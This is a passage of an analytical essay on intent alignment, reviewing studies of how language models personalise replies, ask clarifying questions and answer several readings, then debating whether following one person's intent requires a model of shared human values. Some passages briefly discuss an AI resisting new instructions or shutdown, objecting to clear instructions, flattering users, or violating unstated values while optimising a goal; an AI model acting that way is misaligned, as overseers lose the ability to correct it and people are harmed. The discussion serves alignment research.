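In *UXBench Pro*, Hong, Lei and colleagues (2026) gave seven assistants, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, 1,000 requests based on logs from a Chinese chatbot. Each assistant answered with and without a seven-part profile of the user. A model trained on real users' choices then judged which reply the user would prefer. The table groups users by how they had rated the chatbot's replies over 30 days.

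| User's feedback habit | Share of comparisons won by the reply written with the profile |
|---|---|
| Expressive | 62.8% |
| Critical | 61.3% |
| Lenient | 43.9% |
| Silent | 39.5% |
| Light | 38.1% |

Silent and light users, who rarely rate replies, made up 65.6% of the sample, so the profile made replies worse overall. One likely reason is that a profile reveals little about the tastes of someone who gives no feedback, so any departure from the default is mostly noise. Another is that most assistants wrote shorter replies when they had a profile, and the assistants that shortened their replies most lost most often. GPT-5.5, the only assistant that didn't consistently write shorter replies, improved with a profile in all five groups.

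The profile mattered more at the start of a conversation. Replies written with it won 50.2% of comparisons when there was no earlier dialogue and 39.6% after four or more turns. By then the conversation was probably a better guide to what the person wanted than the profile was.

In a separate test, Hong and colleagues had 19 models predict which of two replies a real user had preferred. Giving the models the user's profile raised their accuracy by an average of 10.7 percentage points when the replies differed in style. Accuracy fell by 1.9 points when one reply showed a better understanding of the user's underlying need, which is closer to a test of inferring intent. But the profile consists mostly of group facts, such as age, region, education and the price of the user's device, so the test doesn't show that information about the individual would also fail to help.

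Even good information about a person can go out of date. In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, Dey, Das and colleagues (2026) showed people 500 conversations and asked which reply they preferred. When the user's preference was clear, 90.4% of choices went to a reply that simply acted on it. When newer evidence cast doubt on that preference, as when someone who prefers savoury food mentions exploring local bakeries, only 8.5% went to such a reply, and 82% went to replies that asked, checked or offered alternatives.

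Eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7, acted mainly on the old preference in 59% of these doubtful cases. When given four replies, two of them suitable, the models chose a suitable one 82.4% of the time, but only 36.9% of the replies they wrote themselves were suitable. Telling the models to adapt tended to make them more cautious even when the preference was clear. So models can rely too heavily on what they know about the person asking, just as they can on what most people want.

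### Whether models ask well

*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models can recognise ambiguous questions but rarely ask about them, and 80% to 95% of their responses contained only an answer. Guessing is often the right choice when a wrong answer would only require the user to send one more message, as may be the case with a factual question.

Dai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, tested how well models that can ask questions find out what someone wants. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard way to describe a series of decisions when something important is hidden, in this case the task the user has in mind. The assistant sees only the conversation. At each turn, it can reply and perhaps learn more, or commit to a task and end the conversation.

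A language model played the user. In one example, the user wants a toy excavator and says, "I need something to keep him busy." After each turn, the assistant ranked 15 possible tasks, the real one and 14 similar ones. Dai and colleagues counted a success if the real task ranked first when the assistant committed to a task. The test therefore measures whether the assistant can identify the task, separately from whether it can carry it out.

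When opening requests were very vague, 14 models had average success rates of 22.0% in shopping, 27.6% in professional work and 32.2% in coding. Random guessing would succeed 6.7% of the time.

People succeeded 48.0% of the time on an easier test, which had more detailed opening requests and covered only five products and 50 sessions. On the same products, the median model scored about 25% and the best scored 36.9%. People did much better than every model at identifying the right antacid and wellington boots, but almost every model beat them on dog treats. With so few products, the size of the human advantage is uncertain.

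The advantage seems to come from the questions people asked. The models were better at working out what the user wanted when they read the conversations that people had conducted, and their median score rose to 49.5%.

Dai and colleagues describe three ways models fail, one of which is committing too early. The GPT-5.4 models committed after one to three turns in every setting, and their uncertainty about the task barely fell in that time. Under the ask-or-guess rule, the decision to stop should depend on how much doubt remains and how serious a mistake would be. But the models that committed early in one setting also did so in the others, so the timing seems to depend more on the model than on either of these.

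Other models ask many questions that don't help enough. Qwen3.5-9B took six to nine turns on average, but identified the right product only 15.8% of the time.

The third failure is to end the conversation without resolving the ambiguity. In one comparison, Qwen3.5-9B ended 53.0% of shopping conversations with a wrong guess it was relatively confident in, and 32.0% with a wrong guess it was uncertain about. After reinforcement learning, confident wrong guesses fell to 18.8% and uncertain ones rose to 57.5%, while successes rose only from 15.2% to 23.6%. The training mostly made the model less sure of its wrong guesses. That could be useful if the model then asked another question or told the user it was unsure.

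Dai and colleagues' main score makes questions very cheap:

score = 1.5 × (rank of the real task, from 0 for last to 1 for first) − 0.02 × (number of turns)

Moving the real task up one place out of 15 adds about 0.107 to the score, enough to offset five more turns. Few shoppers would accept five extra turns for that gain. The experiment is good evidence that models ask poor questions, but weaker evidence that they should ask more questions in everyday use. It also didn't compare users with typical and atypical wants, and the models ran with little or no reasoning.

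### Answering several readings at once

An assistant can also answer several interpretations of a request instead of guessing or asking which one the user meant. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) trained a model to list up to five interpretations, each with its own answer. If a user asks a database for "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", the model gives one query that applies the budget to both genres and another that applies it only to thrillers, and the user picks the one they meant.

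They used reinforcement learning with two rewards:

- For ambiguous requests, the reward is the number of valid answers the model found divided by the number that exist.
- For clear requests, it is the number of valid answers the model found divided by the number of answers it gave.

If an ambiguous request has two valid answers and the model gives both plus a wrong one, it still gets the full reward of 1. If a clear request has one valid answer and the model gives it plus a wrong one, it gets 1/2. Each valid answer counts only once, so the model gains nothing by repeating it. The training data only has to include the valid answers, which are easy to collect when several annotators answer the same question differently.

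The table gives the share of ambiguous requests for which a model found every valid answer. The trained model, a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, was not trained on the third test.

| Test | Small model before training | Best large model, prompted only | Small model after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions in conversation (Abg-CoQA) | 45.5% | 50.4% | 61.0% |
| Database queries (Ambrosia) | 3.8% | 18.3% | 74.1% |
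| Unfamiliar database queries (AmbiQT) | 9.3% | 38.2% | 49.1% |

The small model beat a version of Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters on all three tests. Saparina and Lapata also found that sampling several separate answers didn't recover the range of readings, which fits the earlier evidence that a model often repeats the same reading.

The main disadvantage is that users have to read extra answers, and some might choose a wrong one. For clear questions in conversation, the trained model's answers included the right one 90.9% of the time, but only 40.7% of the answers it gave were right.

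The method also doesn't remove the prior. If every annotator read a question the same way, it counts as clear in the training data, and the second reward teaches the model to leave out any other reading. The method therefore helps people whose reading is uncommon but familiar enough for somebody to have written it down, and not people who meant something no annotator thought of.

### How much evidence each option needs

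The Denver assistant could also show the traveller a flight with stops next to the direct one before booking. Suppose the attention she spends looking at the second flight is worth $1 to her. The table shows when each option becomes better than booking the direct flight immediately, for a preference that one traveller in a hundred has.

| Option | Minimum probability of the rare reading | Evidence needed for the rare reading |
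|---|---|---|
| Show both flights | 0.5% | None |
| Ask a question | 2.5% | About 2.5 to 1 |
| Book the flight with stops without checking | 50% | 99 to 1 |

Personal information can replace the default only when it is strong, such as a plain statement from the requester or a long record of similar choices. Weaker information is more useful as a reason to ask. Asking also limits the damage from a misleading profile, because a traveller who doesn't fit the stereotype gets an unnecessary question rather than the wrong ticket.

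Showing both flights depends even less on the prior, since the assistant needs no evidence about the traveller. But it works only if there are few plausible readings of the request and the assistant can present them before doing anything irreversible. The assistant also has to identify the rare reading, as it does when it asks the traveller to choose between two flights.

An open question, such as "Does anything matter to you besides the time and the price?", avoids that last problem. The status collector can mention her airline status even if the assistant has never considered it. But open questions take more effort to answer, and most travellers would have nothing to add. The question may still be worth asking before buying an expensive, non-refundable ticket. When a mistake is easy to undo, the default is usually good enough.

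## What reliance on typical priors means for intent alignment

The Denver assistant starts from an expectation about what people want, whether it books a flight, asks a question or shows two options. This may be a problem for anyone who hopes to achieve intent alignment without first giving an AI a model of shared human values.

### Why following one person looks easier

In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, Christiano deliberately defines intent alignment narrowly. An aligned AI tries to do the right thing, and working out which thing is right is a separate problem. He compares the AI to a human assistant who is trying their hardest to do what a person, H, wants. Learning more about H makes the assistant more useful but not more aligned, because alignment in this sense is about motives. Christiano admits that "what H wants" is even harder to define than "trying", and he counts clarifying it as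 part of the alignment problem.

The essay *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* describes two kinds of AI that learn what a person wants. An ambitious learner works out the person's preferences about the very long run, well enough to keep pursuing them after the person dies. A narrow learner works out what the person is trying to do now, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. When the person's preferences are unclear or inconsistent, the narrow learner only has to do as well as a human helper would. The ambitious learner has to settle questions that people answer inconsistently, such as how to balance their own welfare against other people's.

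Christiano isn't sure that narrow learning is enough, because people will eventually want to use plans that no human would have thought of. But he thinks it could accomplish a lot. People have clear intermediate goals, such as staying in control of their AI systems and understanding their own wants better, and an AI could use all its ingenuity to pursue those goals.

Seth Herd (2024), in *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, makes a similar case for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a system that has goals and directs its own learning. The system's central goal would be to follow the instructions of its principal, the person in charge, as the principal meant them, and to check before doing anything important. Herd compares this to how a good employee behaves. A good employee who has to increase sales of one product won't do it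 by taking sales from another, because the boss might not want that. The employee also won't arrange a holiday for the boss without asking, even when certain that the boss needs one.

Herd argues that developers could launch such a system without solving ethics first. In the comments on Herd's essay, Matthew Barnett adds that people will pay for AI that helps with their own goals, and that few would pay for AI that worked on whatever was best for humanity.

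### Why a wish might need a whole morality

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a mindless device, the Outcome Pump, which resets time until a specified outcome happens. Your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, so you set the device to get her as far as possible from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If you forbid explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. You can't add exceptions fast enough to fix the wish, because you also care about her health, her state of mind and even the family dog, and you can't foresee which of these the next outcome will threaten.

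Yudkowsky concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality", and that a genie is safe only if it shares all the criteria the wisher would use to judge the result.

Herd might answer that his AGI would understand English. He writes that it would learn only what people tend to mean by what they say, not what its principal wants. But the two are hard to separate. Someone who wants his mother alive and someone who only wants her body out of the building could both shout "Get my mother out of that building!" If they are equally likely to use those words, then by Bayes' rule, hearing them doesn't change the odds of which one is speaking. A listener understands the request because almost nobody wants only the body out. To learn what people mean by an incomplete request, an AI has to learn a lot about what people want.

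### The argument in three steps

These points suggest an argument that intent alignment can't do without a model of shared values:

1. Language models guess intent well because they have a population-typical prior.
2. That prior encodes values that people share.
3. So aligning an AI with one person's intentions already depends on a model of shared values.

The first step is true of some guesses. For example, Gemma's flight recommendations became much more accurate when the simulated travellers' preferences matched those of real travellers, even though Gemma had no more information about any of them. But the prior matters much less when a message makes its sender's intent clear, as in Kwon's tests with requests for blunt criticism.

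It also isn't clear how well models guess. Herd wrote in 2024 that language models understand what people mean more than 90% of the time, but he gave no source. Even if he was right, a model can score that well by always choosing the typical reading, so the figure doesn't show that models serve each person well.

### Four kinds of prior

The second step is harder to defend, because a population-typical prior covers several kinds of assumption and only some of them concern values.

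| Kind of prior | Example of an assumption about the requester | Does it support step 2? |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Wants the answer to open with a summary | No |
| Circumstances | Lives in the United States | No |
| Preferences | Would rather not change planes | No |
| Values | Wouldn't want a stranger to lose their seat | Yes |

Preferences shade into values, but as a rough test, people usually keep to a value even when doing so is to their disadvantage, and they mind when others violate it. A traveller who likes direct flights, for example, doesn't think less of people who change planes. One request can involve both. In Christiano's appointment example, wanting the appointment on Tuesday is a preference, while not wanting to inconvenience anyone is closer to a value.

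The experiments mostly tested the first three kinds. They covered summaries and word limits, which country's laws apply, flight prices and tastes in music. Some tests of personas and digital twins covered moral and political opinions, but people disagree on many of those. The closest thing to a test of shared values was the simulated device that had to free up space without deleting someone's only copy of their work. Evidence that models rely on defaults therefore does not by itself show that they rely on shared values.

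However, these experiments would probably miss shared values even if models relied on them heavily. Values often rule out options before anyone compares them. As Yudkowsky points out, blowing up the building wouldn't occur to a human rescuer. In PersonaMem-v2, all four replies were reasonable, so the test couldn't detect the knowledge a model uses to avoid unreasonable ones.

People's values also differ. One commenter on Herd's essay quotes Wei Dai's point that someone with different life experiences would become a different person with different values. Rohin Shah replied that anyone who accepts this should give up on finding a single true human utility function, a measure of how good every outcome is.

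But the second step can work without such a function, as long as people agree enough for a model to fill in what ordinary requests leave out. Nearly everyone wants the mother to survive the fire, but far fewer would agree on whether doctors should keep her on a ventilator for months afterwards. The second step is most plausible for values so widely shared that requesters wouldn't think to mention them.

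### Predicting values and adopting them

Even if the first two steps are right, the third could mean either that an AI uses shared values to predict what a requester wants or that it adopts them as its own goals. A caterer who loves steak can plan an excellent vegan wedding because she knows what vegans object to, even though she doesn't share their objections.

The difference shows when a requester rejects a value most people hold. Suppose someone asks an assistant to delete old documents, and the assistant assumes they want to keep any that have no backup. They reply that they have checked the list and want everything gone. If the assistant was only predicting what they want, the reply is strong evidence against its prediction, and it should delete the files. If it has adopted the goal of preserving people's work, it has a reason to object no matter how clear the instruction is.

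This test is hard to apply to current models. According to *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (Herd, 2025), developers train models to predict text, follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and solve hard problems. A model that objects may have adopted a value, learned to refuse requests that look a certain way, or given its default assumption too much weight.

The argument so far supports only the predictive version of the third step. An AI needs to know that people usually want their mothers alive to understand the request, but it doesn't follow that the AI must want this too. Its only goal could be to do what the requester wants, and it could use its knowledge of shared values to work out what that is.

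In a note he added to his essay in May 2024, Yudkowsky explains that his claim is about what an AI has to value, and that he never meant that a superintelligent AI would be unable to predict human values. He argues that even the shortest full description of a person's values would be long, so there is a lot to get into the AI's goals. Models' success at guessing intent therefore neither proves nor refutes his claim.

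For AI systems built from language models, the predictive version may not require much extra work. A commenter on a 2023 essay by Barnett contrasts an older picture, in which an AGI works out human values only after it is built, with a newer one, in which developers build it from parts that already represent those values. A developer who wants only intent alignment would still rely on a model of shared values, but wouldn't have to create one separately.

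If an AI uses shared values only to predict what its requester wants, those values protect other people only as long as the AI believes the requester cares about those people. If someone makes it clear that he wants to ruin a rival, a system that is good at inferring intent will recognize that. Herd counts this among the main problems with his own proposal, since instructions can be foolish or malicious. One commenter on his 2025 essay argues that refusal training and lists of forbidden actions won't be enough, and that a capable AI will have to weigh the effects on others itself, which requires value alignment.

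Another commenter doubts that instruction-following avoids the need for value alignment. What a principal means depends on their values, so following instructions perfectly may be equivalent to sharing those values. Herd agrees that following instructions perfectly would require a perfect understanding of the principal's values. But he thinks instruction-following tolerates more mistakes than value alignment, because the AI can ask questions and the principal can explain further.

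One person's values can also be interpreted in several ways. In the same discussion, a commenter gives the example of a smoker who keeps failing to quit. She may want to stop and regard each cigarette as a mistake, or she may want to smoke and be trying to quit only because of social pressure. If she asks an AI to order cigarettes, it could go by what most people in her position want, but she might want something else. Herd, replying to *Intent alignment seems incoherent* (2025), concedes that people don't have many long-term intentions and says he means alignment with what someone wants in the short term. By that definition, the AI should order the cigarettes.

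An AI's motives might also be good enough without being human. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) agrees that strange motives would make it harder to predict how an AI will act in a new situation. But current systems often behave acceptably in situations that their training didn't cover. If alien drives produce that behaviour, he finds this somewhat reassuring. It would weaken Yudkowsky's claim that a safe genie has to share all the wisher's criteria, though good behaviour by today's systems is limited evidence about much more powerful ones.

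### What models' knowledge of human values proves

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argues that language models have made one part of alignment look easier than researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had suggested. An AI can fail to do what someone intends because the instruction doesn't capture the intention, or because the AI isn't motivated to obey. Barnett reads MIRI's earlier work as predicting that both problems would be hard. For example, Nate Soares of MIRI had called the enchanted broom in *Fantasia*, which floods the room while filling Mickey Mouse's cauldron, a fairly realistic depiction of AI.

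GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, generally did what people meant. Barnett also thought it could tell good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an average person, though he didn't claim that it cared about good outcomes. People could ask it for a judgement and get a readable answer, which is more useful than knowledge an AI might hide. He suggested that a later model's answers could serve as an adequate "human value function". Developers would still have to get an AI to care about that function.

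Yudkowsky replied that he had always expected a superintelligent AI to predict people's approval easily. He thinks the hard part is shaping what it wants, and that the complexity of human values makes this harder and more dangerous. Another critic compared Barnett's proposal to a program that dials a random phone number and asks whoever answers what is good. Such a program would be short, but it wouldn't solve alignment.

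Barnett's defenders thought the comparison was unfair because a stranger on the telephone would be slower than the AI and know little about the decision, whereas a language model inside the AI could use everything the AI knew. One of them also asked how anyone could be confident that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and doesn't have them. Vojta Kovarik thinks that current models do care about people's preferences. He sees the problem as whether powerful AI systems will do so robustly, by which he means without also caring about conflicting things and without failing under much stronger optimization.

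The belief-editing experiment with Bayesian-taught Gemma doesn't show whether the model cares about the traveller, because a model can act on its estimate of what a traveller wants either way.

The telephone comparison also bears on intent alignment, because a model that knows nothing about the requester usually gives a fairly typical opinion, as a randomly chosen person does. Barnett's standard is the judgement of ordinary people, so a model could meet it with normative accuracy alone. But in Yudkowsky's story, a wish is safe when the one granting it knows the wisher's own criteria. When those criteria are unusual, the AI needs distinctive accuracy, which the digital-twin studies mostly found to be low.

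### When the requester is unusual

Suppose a woman asks a capable AI to sell her late mother's house and "get the best deal". 95 of every 100 people who make this request want the highest price, but she would rather accept $15,000 less from the family next door, who would keep her mother's garden. The AI turns the family down, sells to a developer and reports an excellent price.

The AI was aligned in Christiano's sense, because it was trying to do what she wanted. Its prior was also accurate for sellers in general. She may have mentioned the garden, but many sellers do, so that was only weak evidence that she would give up money for it.

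She could have corrected the AI before the sale only if she had known about the family's offer. An AI that is confident she wants the highest price has little reason to mention it. Herd's employee would check the plan with her first. Checking would help if the AI told her it was going to accept the highest offer, but not if it told her only that it had found a buyer. Herd also suggests asking an AI in advance how it would interpret various instructions, but she would have to think to ask about this one. If she explains the mistake afterwards, the AI may do better with her next request, but that won't bring back the house and garden.

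Correction also works only if the AI accepts it. Herd notes in a 2025 essay that an AI whose goal is to carry out its latest instruction has a reason to resist a new one, because the new one would stop it from finishing. He proposes giving priority to future instructions, but an AI that has shut down can't follow any, so he would rank shutting down on command above everything else. A typical prior helps here, since almost everyone who gives an instruction also wants the AI to stop if they tell it to.

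It might seem that few people will run into a wrong default, but that depends on how many judgements a task involves. Suppose a task requires 20 separate judgements, and the typical answer to each is right for 95% of people. If the judgements are independent, the share of people for whom all 20 defaults are right is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

So almost two-thirds of people would have at least one unusual want that affects the task. With 50 judgements, 92% would. In reality, unusual wants probably cluster in the same people, so fewer people would get a wrong default, but those who did would get more of them. Either way, an AI that takes on longer tasks with less supervision will make more of these mistakes, even if its prior is as accurate as before.

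### When nobody has faced the choice before

A prior can also be thin because people haven't had to make a similar choice. Rohin Shah (2019), in *What is narrow value learning?*, points out that in new situations people haven't developed the criteria for judging the outcome. Yudkowsky's fire would be such a situation if the mother's body were crushed and a cryonics team were waiting outside to freeze her head in the hope that future doctors could revive her.

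An AI could reason from more familiar cases, but the answer depends on which case it uses. It should probably go ahead if it treats freezing as emergency medicine, but follow the family's customs if it treats freezing as a kind of burial. Information about the requester may not help either, because he may never have thought about cryonics. If so, he has no existing intention for the AI to infer and no settled want to guide his corrections. If the AI asks him, the wording of the question could influence his answer.

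Christiano's intermediate goals offer a partial solution. The AI doesn't need to know what someone would want in every new situation if it knows that they want to stay in control, understand the choice and have time to think. Similarly, Herd's employee would consult the boss before committing the company to a plan for a European division, even if the plan seemed sure to work, because each plan would open up some opportunities and close off others.

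But this solution also relies on a population-typical prior, about how people want to make decisions. That prior is probably more reliable than any prior about cryonics, since people have far more experience of being consulted or ignored than of cryonics. It is less useful when there is no time to consult anyone or when every option is irreversible, as in the fire.

Correction also works badly when the requester can't tell whether the AI was right. A commenter on Herd's 2024 essay gives the example of asking which politician to elect. The AI can tell the truth or tell the person what they want to hear, and the person has no quick way to check which it did. If people correct the AI only when they dislike an answer, they may teach it to be agreeable.

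Even a familiar request can lead to an unprecedented choice if the AI considers enough ways of carrying it out. Suppose one plan in 10,000 achieves the stated goal exceptionally well by violating a value that nobody thought to mention. An AI that considers 10 plans has a 0.1% chance of finding at least one such plan. If it considers 100,000 independent plans, the chance is

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.995%

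If the AI then picks the plan that best achieves the stated goal, it will almost certainly violate that value. To prevent this, a model of shared values has to cover ordinary plans and also reject plans unlike any that people have considered. A more capable AI therefore needs a better model of values, even if people ask it for the same things.

### People also rely on what is typical

One reply is that people depend on typical priors too, as they did with new partners in the communication games. A new human assistant would also book the direct flight to Denver, and nobody would doubt that the assistant was trying to help. If a human assistant can rely on such priors and still be aligned with an employer, an AI should be able to as well.

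An AI that knows what people typically want doesn't have to guess without a prior, but this is less reassuring about the mistakes it might still make. A human assistant usually shares many of the values they use to predict what other people want. If a human rescuer misunderstood a request to get someone's mother out of a building, they still wouldn't want to kill her. An AI that uses shared values only for prediction doesn't have this second safeguard.

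Human assistants also differ from one another in what they misunderstand, so a client whose assistant keeps getting them wrong can hire another. If millions of people use the same model, everyone with a particular unusual preference may get the same wrong guess. A human assistant also usually handles fewer tasks than a model and works more slowly, which gives the client more chances to notice a mistake before it does much harm.

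### What each hypothesis would imply

How much intent alignment depends on shared values also depends on which of the three hypotheses about models' guesses is right.

| If a model relies on | Intent alignment would |
|---|---|
| Only what most people want | Depend entirely on the population-typical prior, and fail atypical requesters whenever their wording doesn't reveal what they want |
| Only information about the requester | Not need a model of shared values, but need the requester to reveal every value that matters |
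| Both | Need a model of shared values as a starting point, and rely on it less for wants that the requester has revealed |

If the first hypothesis is right, a model that appears to follow one person's intentions is mostly serving the average person. Telling such a model to serve only its principal wouldn't fix this, because it would still be wrong about what an unusual principal wants.

If the second hypothesis were true, the first step of the argument would be false, which would be the best news for anyone who hopes to avoid shared values. But a model that fit this hypothesis would be awkward to use and possibly dangerous. It would understand "Get my mother out of that building!" only after learning that the speaker wanted his mother alive, and he would have to explain many other things that a human rescuer takes for granted.

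If models combine evidence about a person with assumptions about what most people want, their reliance on shared values would shrink more for some questions than for others. An assistant could gradually correct its assumptions about stops and prices from a traveller's bookings. But even from hundreds of bookings, it would learn almost nothing about whether she would let a stranger lose a seat for her sake, so it would still have to assume that she shares the usual view.
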